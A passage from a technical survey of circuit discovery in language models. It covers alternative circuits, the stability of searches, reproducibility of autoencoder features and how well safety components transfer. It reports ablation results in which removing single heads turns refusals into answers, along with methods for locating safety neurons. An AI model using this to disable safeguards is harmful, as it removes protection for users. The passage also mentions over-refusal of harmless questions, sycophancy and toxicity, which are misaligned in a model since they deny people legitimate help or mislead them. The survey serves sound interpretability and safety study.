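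They use the link between sufficient and breaking sets to look for the smallest circuit. In the model with sufficient sets AB, CD and AD, their algorithm first removes single components and finds no breaking sets. It then removes pairs and finds that AC, AD and BD are breaking sets. No single component is in all three, so a sufficient set must have at least two members. The algorithm picks a pair that includes a member of each breaking set, such as AB, and tests it. AB works, which proves that it is a smallest sufficient set. If a candidate fails, its size is still a lower limit for the smallest circuit, and the algorithm goes on to look for larger breaking sets.

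The tests rely on verification software, which proves a bound for all inputs in a region instead of checking samples. On four small image networks, the greedy search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit when it verified robustness to input changes, compared with less than a second when it used ordinary sampling. The verified circuits averaged 7–30 components, slightly more than the sampled ones. All the verified circuits matched the network throughout the region, but only 10–47% of the sampled ones did.

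Hadad and colleagues did not test language models, and they acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to the largest networks. Their search for the smallest circuit tried breaking sets of up to three components. In a model with 1,024 heads, the same search would cover about 178 million triples, each requiring its own proof.

### Two nearly separate circuits for the name task

Researchers can search a language model directly for alternative circuits, without proving that any of them is minimal. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by penalising a search for reusing connections it had already found.

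Their method trains a mask over the connections, as edge pruning does. The objective rewards a circuit for performing the task with every other connection at zero, for being small, and for being complete, which means that the model fails when the circuit is removed. After finding a first circuit R, they search again with an additional penalty,

(1/N) × (the sum of pₑ over all connections e in R),

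where N is the number of connections in the model and pₑ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new search favours keeping connection e. The second search can still reuse a connection, but only if its benefit outweighs the penalty.

This produced two circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

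| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections found in either, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%. On eight other benchmarks, which test grammar and code completion, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and scored between 91% and 100%.

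The last row of the table shows that the circuits are not independent. Removing circuit A makes the model fail, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections are still in place. Under monotonicity, circuit B must depend on some of the 96 shared connections. The reward for completeness encourages this overlap by favouring circuits that are breaking sets as well as sufficient sets. If monotonicity holds, a breaking set must include part of every sufficient set, so two disjoint circuits could not both satisfy the objective.

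The overlap also depends on what counts as a component. Each circuit includes roughly 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, counting a head's different inputs separately, and the two circuits share 64.2% of the components found in either. They differ more in how the components are connected. An experimenter who removes whole heads could not remove one circuit without damaging the other.

The number of alternative circuits also depends on how strictly a circuit must match the model. Chen and colleagues repeated edge pruning with different random seeds. When they required the circuit to reproduce the model's full predictions, the two least similar circuits for the name task had an overlap of 0.34. When they scored circuits only on the task, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. A looser criterion accepts more circuits, so some of the variety comes from the criterion rather than the model.

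### A path of three connections

Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times on the name task. Together the circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all of them. If each circuit were a random 3% of the connections, there would be practically no chance of even one appearing in all 20. The researchers nevertheless take the fact that the overlap shrinks as more circuits are compared as evidence against a common core. When they kept only those 11 connections, accuracy was still above 90%, so most of the roughly 930 connections in an average circuit add little to its accuracy.

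An exhaustive search within the 11 connections found a circuit of three that scored 86.7% alone. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to a late attention head, and then to the output. The researchers then removed these connections from the otherwise intact model.

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
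| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

In the full model, cutting any one of the three connections leaves the behaviour intact, but cutting any two breaks it, so each pair is a minimal breaking set. In the isolated path, cutting any one connection stops information from reaching the output. The large positive interaction is surprising because connections in series would normally have a negative interaction. At least some of the three must also affect the behaviour through other routes.

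The path passes through the copy-suppressing head described earlier, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. In the three-connection circuit, no connection feeds the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so it should attend equally to every token so far. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once. A head that suppresses the names it reads would lower the wrong name's score more, so the right name would score higher. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves the task differently from the intact model.

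For the name task as a whole, the three connections look hard to replace. Removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80%. But when Chen and colleagues split the prompts into those where the right name comes first and those where it comes second, they found sparse circuits for each half that worked well without any of the three connections.

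They conclude that even this core is not essential. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name without checking which name is repeated. It would be a sufficient set for half the prompts and useless on the other half. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes this more plausible. Circuits transferred in only one direction in 86 of 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Overlap was a poor guide to transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way, and 0.45 for neither.

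The split is also evidence against monotonicity. With the three connections removed, the full model was right on 31.2% of an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt, so its accuracy on at least one kind was 31.2% or lower. A circuit that worked well on that kind lacked the same three connections and most of the others, so removing more connections had restored the behaviour.

### A theorem about why alternatives exist

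Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. A network has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, so some different circuits must give nearly the same output.

The proof first assigns each connection a list of numbers, its contribution to every score on every test prompt. It assumes that these contributions add up, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' lists. It then divides the range of possible sums into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box, so each of their scores differs by at most δ. If enough circuits share a box, some pair of them must also overlap little. If the model prefers its chosen answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in the scores cannot change that answer.

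The assumption of additivity rules out self-repair, because it requires each connection to contribute the same amount whichever others are missing. The proof also leaves out normalisation. Its most consequential assumption is that a reduced circuit's scores stay close to the full model's. The counting argument does not establish this, because it shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree on a wrong answer.

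The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each attention head and MLP block as one removable part, and GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which form 2¹⁵⁶ sets. With one score per prompt and only two boxes per score, 156 prompts would give 2¹⁵⁶ boxes, so with that many prompts or more, the argument doesn't guarantee that any two circuits match. Finer components would allow more prompts, but the experiments are still better evidence than the theorem for alternative circuits in GPT-2.

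### Are the alternatives separate mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are already active in the intact model and so are not backups. If so, these circuits would be a case of the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller described.

Testing a circuit in isolation can't establish this. To isolate one, the researchers switch off about 96% of the model's connections, which is far more damage than removing a few heads, and that is already enough to activate the backup heads. A component that is inactive in the intact model, or even pushes it away from the right answer, could still pass. Measuring what each circuit contributes while the rest of the model is working would be a more direct test.

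Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found for one frequency group generally helped with the others. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens.

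To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result on the copying task somewhat more credible, although the circuits were too coarse to reveal differences between token positions or between features within a component.

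The shared core in this study resembles the 11 connections common to the name-task circuits. In both cases, the large circuits overlap little, but they share a small part that performs most of the task. Comparing only the percentage overlap would hide this shared part.

A single circuit can also have more than one explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed all candidate explanations in toy networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Several circuits met the usual criteria, as did several interpretations of what the components computed and several ways of matching a proposed algorithm to parts of the network. Finding the same circuit twice would therefore not establish how it works.

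### Does refusal have disjoint sufficient sets?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not test refusal, but existing ablation results limit what a search for refusal circuits could find. If removing one component ends a refusal, then under monotonicity that component belongs to every sufficient set, so no two sufficient sets can be disjoint. In one chat model, Zhou and colleagues turned many refusals into answers by removing a single head, chosen separately for each prompt. If monotonicity holds and the new answers reflect a loss of refusal, then refusal on those prompts had no two disjoint sufficient sets.

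This conclusion applies only to the ablation method that produced it. The other method had little effect, so disjoint sets remain possible. The silent refusal features in Llama and Gemma also suggest redundancy, but they show only that the breaking sets needed several members. That can happen without disjoint sufficient sets, as in the model where any two of three components are enough.

A direct test could apply the overlap penalty to a search for circuits that preserve refusal. The prompts would have to include harmless requests that the circuit must answer. Otherwise a circuit that always produces "I'm sorry" would count as sufficient, and the search might return many such circuits that play no part in recognising harm.

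## Does a repeated search find the same set?

A repeated search usually returns a set that overlaps only partly with the first one. A search with new prompts or a new random start often finds more than half of the original set again, while one with a different but equally defensible analysis setting can find almost none of it. Even then, the two sets may have the same function.

In computing, a seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Papers report "stability across seeds" for four different experiments.

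| What the seed changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Which prompts the researchers sample | The model and the search method |
| Random choices within the search, such as the starting values of a learned mask | The model, the method and the prompts |
| The starting weights of a feature dictionary (a sparse autoencoder) | The model and the text used to train the dictionary |
| The training of the language model itself | The design of the model |

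A search that is stable in one of these experiments may not be stable in the others. For example, it could return the same set from every random start but a different set for each sample of prompts. Retraining the language model produces a new model, so the retraining experiment tests whether a set carries over to other models, not whether the search is repeatable.

### Sampling different prompts

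A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on which prompts are sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small by replacing the value of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

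This much variation mainly affects components near the cut-off. Suppose a connection needs an average effect of 1 to be included in the set, and its true average is 1.02. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by 0.05, and the connection falls below the cut-off in about 35% of searches. A connection with a true average of 2 would practically never be excluded.

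Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole searches on the name task, on verb agreement and on completing a date with a later year. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.

| What changed | Average overlap (IoU) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
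|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the old prompts disturbed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism withstands changes in wording better than sampling noise, but new prompts also introduce sampling noise. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

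They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap reaches 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own circuits fell well short of this, and those in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small. They also caution that instability may mean a behaviour has several valid circuits, but that noise alone can also cause it.

### Random starts and searches for safety components

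A greedy search that tests components in a fixed order returns the same set whenever the prompts are the same. Learned masks vary between runs because they start from random values and training adds noise. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from twelve random starts, and these typically overlapped by only 0.5–0.7.

Few studies of safety components report repeating the search with a different random seed or different prompts. *NeST* (2026), which describes a way to tune only a model's safety neurons, reports both tests. It identifies these neurons with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. When the researchers changed the seed for training the probe, the sets of neurons overlapped by 0.77 on average, and by about 0.9 in two Llama models. Sets from two different collections of harmful prompts overlapped by 0.90 on average, so changing the seed altered the set more,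 on average, than changing the prompts did.

According to *NeST*, the neurons selected under some seeds but not others are mainly borderline or redundant. Omitting a borderline neuron hardly matters for safety, but an omitted redundant neuron could sustain refusal by itself once its partner is ablated. Ablating the changing neurons together with the stable ones could distinguish the two cases, which overlap figures can't do.

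In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the seed determines which example prompts the search uses. The researchers looked for circuits of features behind toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, using two samples of prompts for each. The connections in the circuits from the two samples overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The method then averages the directions of a circuit's features into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. These vectors were much more alike than the circuits, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and reduced the unwanted behaviour by nearly the same amount with either sample. Averaging over many features makes the result insensitive to which ones the search picked.

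In a third test, Liu and colleagues compared the results from two halves of their prompts and found an overlap of 0.89. None of the three tests repeats a search for a minimal breaking set for refusal. Liu and colleagues scored each neuron separately, which makes a stable list more likely because two neurons that do the same job can both score highly. A search for a minimal sufficient set has to keep one and drop the other, so a small change in the prompts may change which one it keeps.

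### Changing the analysis settings

Even with one model and one set of prompts, a researcher must choose what replaces the ablated values, how to score the output and where to set the cut-off. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can strongly affect how well a given circuit appears to reproduce the model.

The same choices affect which circuit a search returns. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the later-year task in a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, but two of those circuits, one with 10 connections and one with 28, shared only three connections.

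Verb agreement gave the opposite result. The circuits from the other six settings overlapped with the most typical circuit by 0.53–0.96, but every circuit disagreed with the model on about three quarters of the prompts. So a search can be fairly consistent and still not find a set that reproduces the behaviour.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings far more widely. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts who used circuits for this purpose would file compatible accounts. He registered his analysis plan before running the main experiment. For the name task in GPT-2 small, he combined options from published implementations for seven choices, which gave 15,840 combinations. The search found a circuit that met the chosen threshold in 7,561 of them.

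A fixed program turned each circuit into a short conclusion that gave its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed) and the layers where most of it lay (early, middle or late). The conclusions differed in 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common conclusion was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%).

The circuits themselves had a median overlap of 4%, but this is low in large part because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1% with it. Based on the number of circuits Mahale lists at each size, about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, so they could not have overlapped by more than 4%, however similarly the searches ranked the connections.

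To find out which choices caused the disagreement, Mahale compared only pairs of circuits that had one choice in common.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different conclusions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

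The evaluation metric made the largest difference. Two of the four metrics are nearly opposites, since comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing the circuit and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness suits a search for a breaking set and sufficiency suits a search for a sufficient set, so some of the disagreement comes from searching for different kinds of set. The results also include far more circuits from comprehensiveness (3,947) than from sufficiency (877).

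Holding the seed fixed removed almost none of the disagreement in Mahale's study. The seed selects the prompts there, so the result seems to conflict with the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after resampling. But Mahale's conclusions are coarse, and many of a circuit's connections can change without moving it from the early to the late layers. His comparison also lets every other choice vary, which can hide an effect of the seed.

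Suppose there are two metrics and two seeds, and the conclusion is "early" for metric 1 with seed 1 and for metric 2 with seed 2, and "late" for the other two combinations. Changing only the seed then always reverses the conclusion. Yet pairs of searches with the same seed disagree half the time, as often as pairs chosen at random, so holding the seed fixed appears to have no effect on agreement. Analysis settings can interact just as components do, so comparing searches that differ only in the seed would test the seed's effect more directly.

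### Why random circuits looked more consistent

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones. Conclusions differed in 68% of pairs of random circuits and 73% of pairs of real circuits, so the searches appeared less consistent than choosing connections at random.

This comparison is misleading because it pools circuits of very different sizes. About 45% of the circuits had 1,000 or more connections. Random circuits that large touch all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, so they all lead to the same conclusion, which lowers the overall rate of disagreement. The table shows how often conclusions differed between circuits of equal size.

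| Connections in each circuit | Real circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Across all pairs of equal-size circuits, the real circuits disagreed in 27% of cases and the random ones in 42%, so the searches find something that chance does not. However, the 27% also depends heavily on the mix of sizes. Pairs of 10-connection circuits make up about 53% of the equal-size pairs, and pairs of 10,000-connection circuits, which never disagree, make up another 36%. A different threshold rule would have changed this mix and therefore the figure.

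### Do different circuits do the same thing?

If circuits with few connections in common produced the same answers, the disagreement over structure would matter less. Mahale checked this by recording which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa compares this agreement with what would be expected if the two circuits' successes were unrelated:

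κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, so the observed agreement was barely above the 59.7% expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about their 75 circuits for copying a token. They ran each search three times, with new prompts from the same frequency group. In the largest of the five Pythia models, only 21–27% of the connections found for a group appeared in all three searches. But when they tested a circuit on prompts from another of the three samples, it was almost exactly as accurate as on its own prompts. The ratio of the two accuracies averaged between 0.99 and 1.02 in each of the five models.

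They also examined the connections that the search had found for only one frequency group. Alone, these connections produced no correct answers. When added to the connections common to all groups, they raised the largest model's accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own group and 73 points on the others, so connections that looked specialised for rare words were almost as useful for common ones.

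However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the same model, circuits from the two rarer groups scored 92% on prompts with more common words, while those from the two more common groups scored only 72% on prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others.

The results conflict with Mahale's partly because the two studies compared different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method, metric and ablation fixed and changed only the prompts. In the four larger models, each of their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale also changed the method, and his smallest circuits were right on only about half of the examples, no better than guessing between the two names, so they had little function to share.

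The studies also measured agreement differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a circuit succeeds under other conditions, while kappa depends on whether two circuits fail on the same examples. Suppose two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, but their kappa is 0. An experimenter who wants a working substitute could use either circuit, even though kappa alone would suggest that the two are unrelated.

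The circuits in the Pythia models may have had a low kappa too. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Their average accuracies were 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. This rough calculation suggests that agreement on individual examples adds little to the case for a common mechanism. The stronger evidence is that the shared core recovers almost all of the performance and that activations can be swapped between frequency groups. A low kappa would not show that the mechanisms are separate, though, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism can fail on different examples.

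Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules and found a real difference between the circuits for each. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 in repeated searches, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Circuits can also appear to share a function because the test is lenient. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was 12–62%, depending on the model, when they kept only the connections common to all frequency groups, and 51–99% when they also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components. Researchers who isolate whole heads may therefore attribute performance to a circuit when it depends on connections that the search never selected.

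### Retraining the feature dictionary

Searches over features have another source of variation, because researchers must first train the sparse autoencoder that produces the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

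The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of the two dictionaries one to one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the vectors that detect the features and once on the vectors that write them. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

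Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features by this test, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. These percentages are shares of a single dictionary, so the intersection over union (IoU) is lower, at 0.42/(2 − 0.42) = 0.27 for Pythia-160M and 0.30/(2 − 0.30) = 0.18 for Llama 3 8B.

Training more dictionaries kept producing new features. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these had clear meanings. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer words. Researchers who use only one dictionary may therefore miss features that another would contain.

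The overlap depends on how researchers train the dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and those trained for longer overlapped more. An older design that penalises total activation was more stable than the newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries of the older design. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may make features look more reproducible than they are.

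Two dictionaries can perform almost equally well even when few of their features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token one, but only 2% of its features had a close match in that dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they had started from independent random weights, fewer features could have matched.

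More data may not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge on the same features as the data grows, but only if every best solution contains the same features. That condition can fail when several features lie in one plane. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be combined to reach every point in a plane, and so can the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees. One training run may therefore learn the first pair and another the second.

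*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under a new seed, while the other 80 reappeared under almost every seed. The plane was partly reproducible. If refusal features in a real model behave like this, two researchers could publish different lists of features that span nearly the same subspace. Removing the whole subspace would have the same effect with either list, but removing a single listed feature might not. Comparing the subspaces as well as the lists would show whether two searches found different mechanisms or described the same one differently.

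### Voting over many searches

One way to handle unstable searches is to run many and keep only the components that nearly all of them select. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions. A component joins the circuit if more than a share τ of the searches select it. It is left out if more than τ reject it, or if neither share exceeds τ, in which case the method abstains.

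The guarantee rests on a simple observation. Suppose someone replaces r examples in the original dataset. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them anyway, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A component with a share above τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which holds for every r up to

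log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These values give a limit of 1.17, so the result covers one changed example. That change can lower a share by at most 40 points, so a share above 95% stays above 55%. The result holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of votes.

The experiments on GPT-2 small used deletion probabilities of up to 99% and obtained guarantees for up to 59 changed prompts. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so a 99% deletion probability left each search with one prompt on average. The guarantee is strong because no single prompt has much influence on the vote, but it applies to a vote among searches on tiny samples.

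The paper says that the certified circuit cannot change within these limits, but the proof covers only the majority vote on each component. If a component's share falls from 96% to 60%, most searches still select it, but the 95% rule abstains and the component drops out of the circuit. The certificate also assumes that the model, the search method and other settings stay the same, so it does not cover the disagreements that Mahale measured.

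Anani and colleagues tested the effect of the seed by running the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 image categories in an image-recognition network. The average overlap was 0.97, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable categories. The seed determines only which images each search leaves out. With 1,000 votes, the estimate of a share near 95% is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, so only components very close to the threshold can enter or leave the set between runs. We would expect high overlap from so much averaging. Anani and colleagues did not report the same test for a language model.

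Voting takes little computation when a search simply averages a score over examples. The researchers could save the score for each image and reuse it, so 1,000 votes took only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. A greedy search can't reuse scores this way, because each removal changes the scores that follow. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of graphics-processor time for their 75 greedy searches, or nearly 10 hours each. At that rate, 1,000 votes would take almost 10,000 hours.

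A search can return the same set every time even when another set works equally well. In the earlier toy model, A and B back each other up, so A, C and D would sustain refusal as well as B, C and D do. A greedy search in alphabetical order always keeps B, C and D, so every vote would be the same and the certificate would be as strong as the method allows.

Redundancy can also cause voting to discard components the behaviour depends on. Suppose small differences between prompts lead the search to keep A half the time and B the other half. Each gets 50% of the votes, so the method abstains on both and returns only C and D, which are not enough to sustain refusal.

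Similarly, in the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered almost all of it. A strict vote does not always reduce accuracy, since the certified circuits for GPT-2 small kept full accuracy on their three tasks. A researcher can check for this loss by running the voted set alone and by counting how often components appear together. In the toy model, A and B each appear in half of the circuits but never in the same one, which would mark them as possible substitutes.

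## Do the sets carry over to other datasets and models?

A set of safety components usually carries over only in part to another dataset. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the same searches with ten datasets. In most cases, 28% to 72% of the components found with at least one dataset were found with all ten. A list of components can carry over directly only between models that share a base model. Component positions do not correspond between other models, so researchers have to compare what the components do.

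### Ten datasets and four search methods

Researchers often call the weights behind a model's safe behaviour its safety region. Li and colleagues argue that such a region should meet three conditions. Changing it should affect the model's safety, the change should leave other abilities intact, and a search should find the same region whichever harmful prompts it uses. Earlier papers had tested the first two conditions to some extent, so their study tested the third.

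The researchers ran four published methods, counting SNIP and Wanda as one because both scores come from a single paper. For each of three methods, they used ten identification datasets of 128 to 2,000 examples each. The first dataset came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were random samples of the same size from a public collection of harmful questions.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap (IoU) of ten sets | Overlap without components for ordinary tasks |
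|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights that most affect the model's loss on refusals | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights that most affect the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights whose removal most changes the model's internal state | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | The largest weights in small matrices added during safety training | 0.39 and 0.45, but 0.01 in one model | 0.08 and 0.09, but 0.001 in one model |
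| SafeLayer | A run of consecutive middle layers | No reproducible set | No reproducible set |

The first four rows cover models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Model size made little difference to the overlap with SNIP, which was 0.29–0.42 in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.28–0.42 in one with 13 billion. The overlap of 0.01 came from NLSR in a Mistral model. NLSR trains its added matrices on the identification dataset before selecting any weights, so its scores also reflect differences between training runs.

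### How to read an overlap score

An overlap score means little without knowing how much random sets would overlap. If two random sets each contain a share q of all components, their expected overlap is about

q / (2 − q).

The expected overlap between two random sets is 0.005 for sets of 1%, 0.047 for sets of 9% and 0.11 for sets of 20%. For ten random sets of 1%, it is about 10⁻¹⁹. SNIP's ten sets of 1% in the smaller Llama 2 model overlapped by 0.29, far above chance.

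But 0.29 is also far from the score of 1 that a fixed region would give. A ten-way overlap is much stricter than a pairwise one, because a component counts as shared only if all ten searches find it, but counts toward the total if any one of them does. Adding another dataset therefore can't raise the score and may lower it.

Suppose ten searches each return 100 components, and the same 80 appear every time. If the other 20 are different in every search, any two sets overlap by 80/120 = 0.67, but all ten overlap by 80/280 = 0.29. If each search instead draws its other 20 at random from the same 40 borderline components, the stable core is still 80, but the ten-way overlap is about 80/120 = 0.67.

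For ten sets of equal size with an overlap of x, the share of each set that appears in all ten must lie between

10x / (9 + x) and 10x / (1 + 9x).

The lower limit applies when nine of the ten searches find every unstable component, and the upper limit when only one does.

| Ten-way overlap | Share of each set that all ten contain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1–9% |
| 0.28 | 30–80% |
| 0.72 | 74–96% |

Wanda's best result therefore implies a large stable core, and SNIP's worst is compatible with either a small or a fairly large one. NLSR's result of 0.01 in Mistral implies almost no stable core, but it is still well above chance, since ten independent sets of 20% would overlap by about 0.0000001.

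These limits also explain part of an apparent conflict with *NeST*, which found an average overlap of 0.90 between the neurons from two harmful datasets. If ten sets each overlapped pairwise by 0.90, and every component outside their shared core appeared in only one set, their ten-way overlap would be just 0.64, close to SafeNeuron's 0.62 in Llama 2.

Overlap also depends on the cut-off. When Li and colleagues loosened SNIP's cut-off in that model from the top 1% of weights to the top 9%, the ten-way overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so two studies' overlap scores are comparable only if their sets contain similar shares of the model.

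### What remains without the components for ordinary tasks

A component can rank highly on harmful prompts because the model needs it for any prompt. To exclude such components, Li and colleagues also ran each method on harmless instructions and removed the components it found there from the ten safety sets. The overlap between the sets fell sharply for every method. For example, SNIP's safety sets each held 1% of the smaller Llama 2 model's weights, and removing those that were also in the top 2% for harmless instructions lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18.

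The size of the fall shows the minimum share of the stable core that also served ordinary tasks. With SafeNeuron in Llama 2, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Before the deletion, of every 100 neurons that appeared in at least one of the ten sets, 62 appeared in all ten. Even if the deletion removed none of the other 38, at most about 7 of the 62 remained, because 7/(7 + 38) is about 0.16. So at least 88% of the neurons that all ten searches found also ranked highly on harmless instructions. The same calculation gives at least 46% for the SNIP example.

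Two searches can find sets that overlap well above chance because both pick up weights that matter for understanding text in general, so random sets are too lenient a benchmark. The overlap between a set from harmful prompts and one from harmless prompts is a stricter benchmark.

However, the deletion may not leave a purer version of the safety mechanism. Some of the deleted components may be essential to refusal, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful. Li and colleagues also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), who looked for directions in the weights that affect only safety and found that the directions safety training had changed amplified helpful and safe behaviour equally.

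### The layer method that did not replicate

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of requests to find the layers where a harmful and a harmless request begin to differ more than two harmless ones do. Li and colleagues obtained similar curves with all ten harmful datasets in each of four models.

To find the exact boundaries, the second stage multiplies the weights of a candidate run of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The method assumes that strengthening a safety layer increases these mistaken refusals and that strengthening any other layer reduces them. It extends the run one layer at a time and places the upper boundary where the count peaks.

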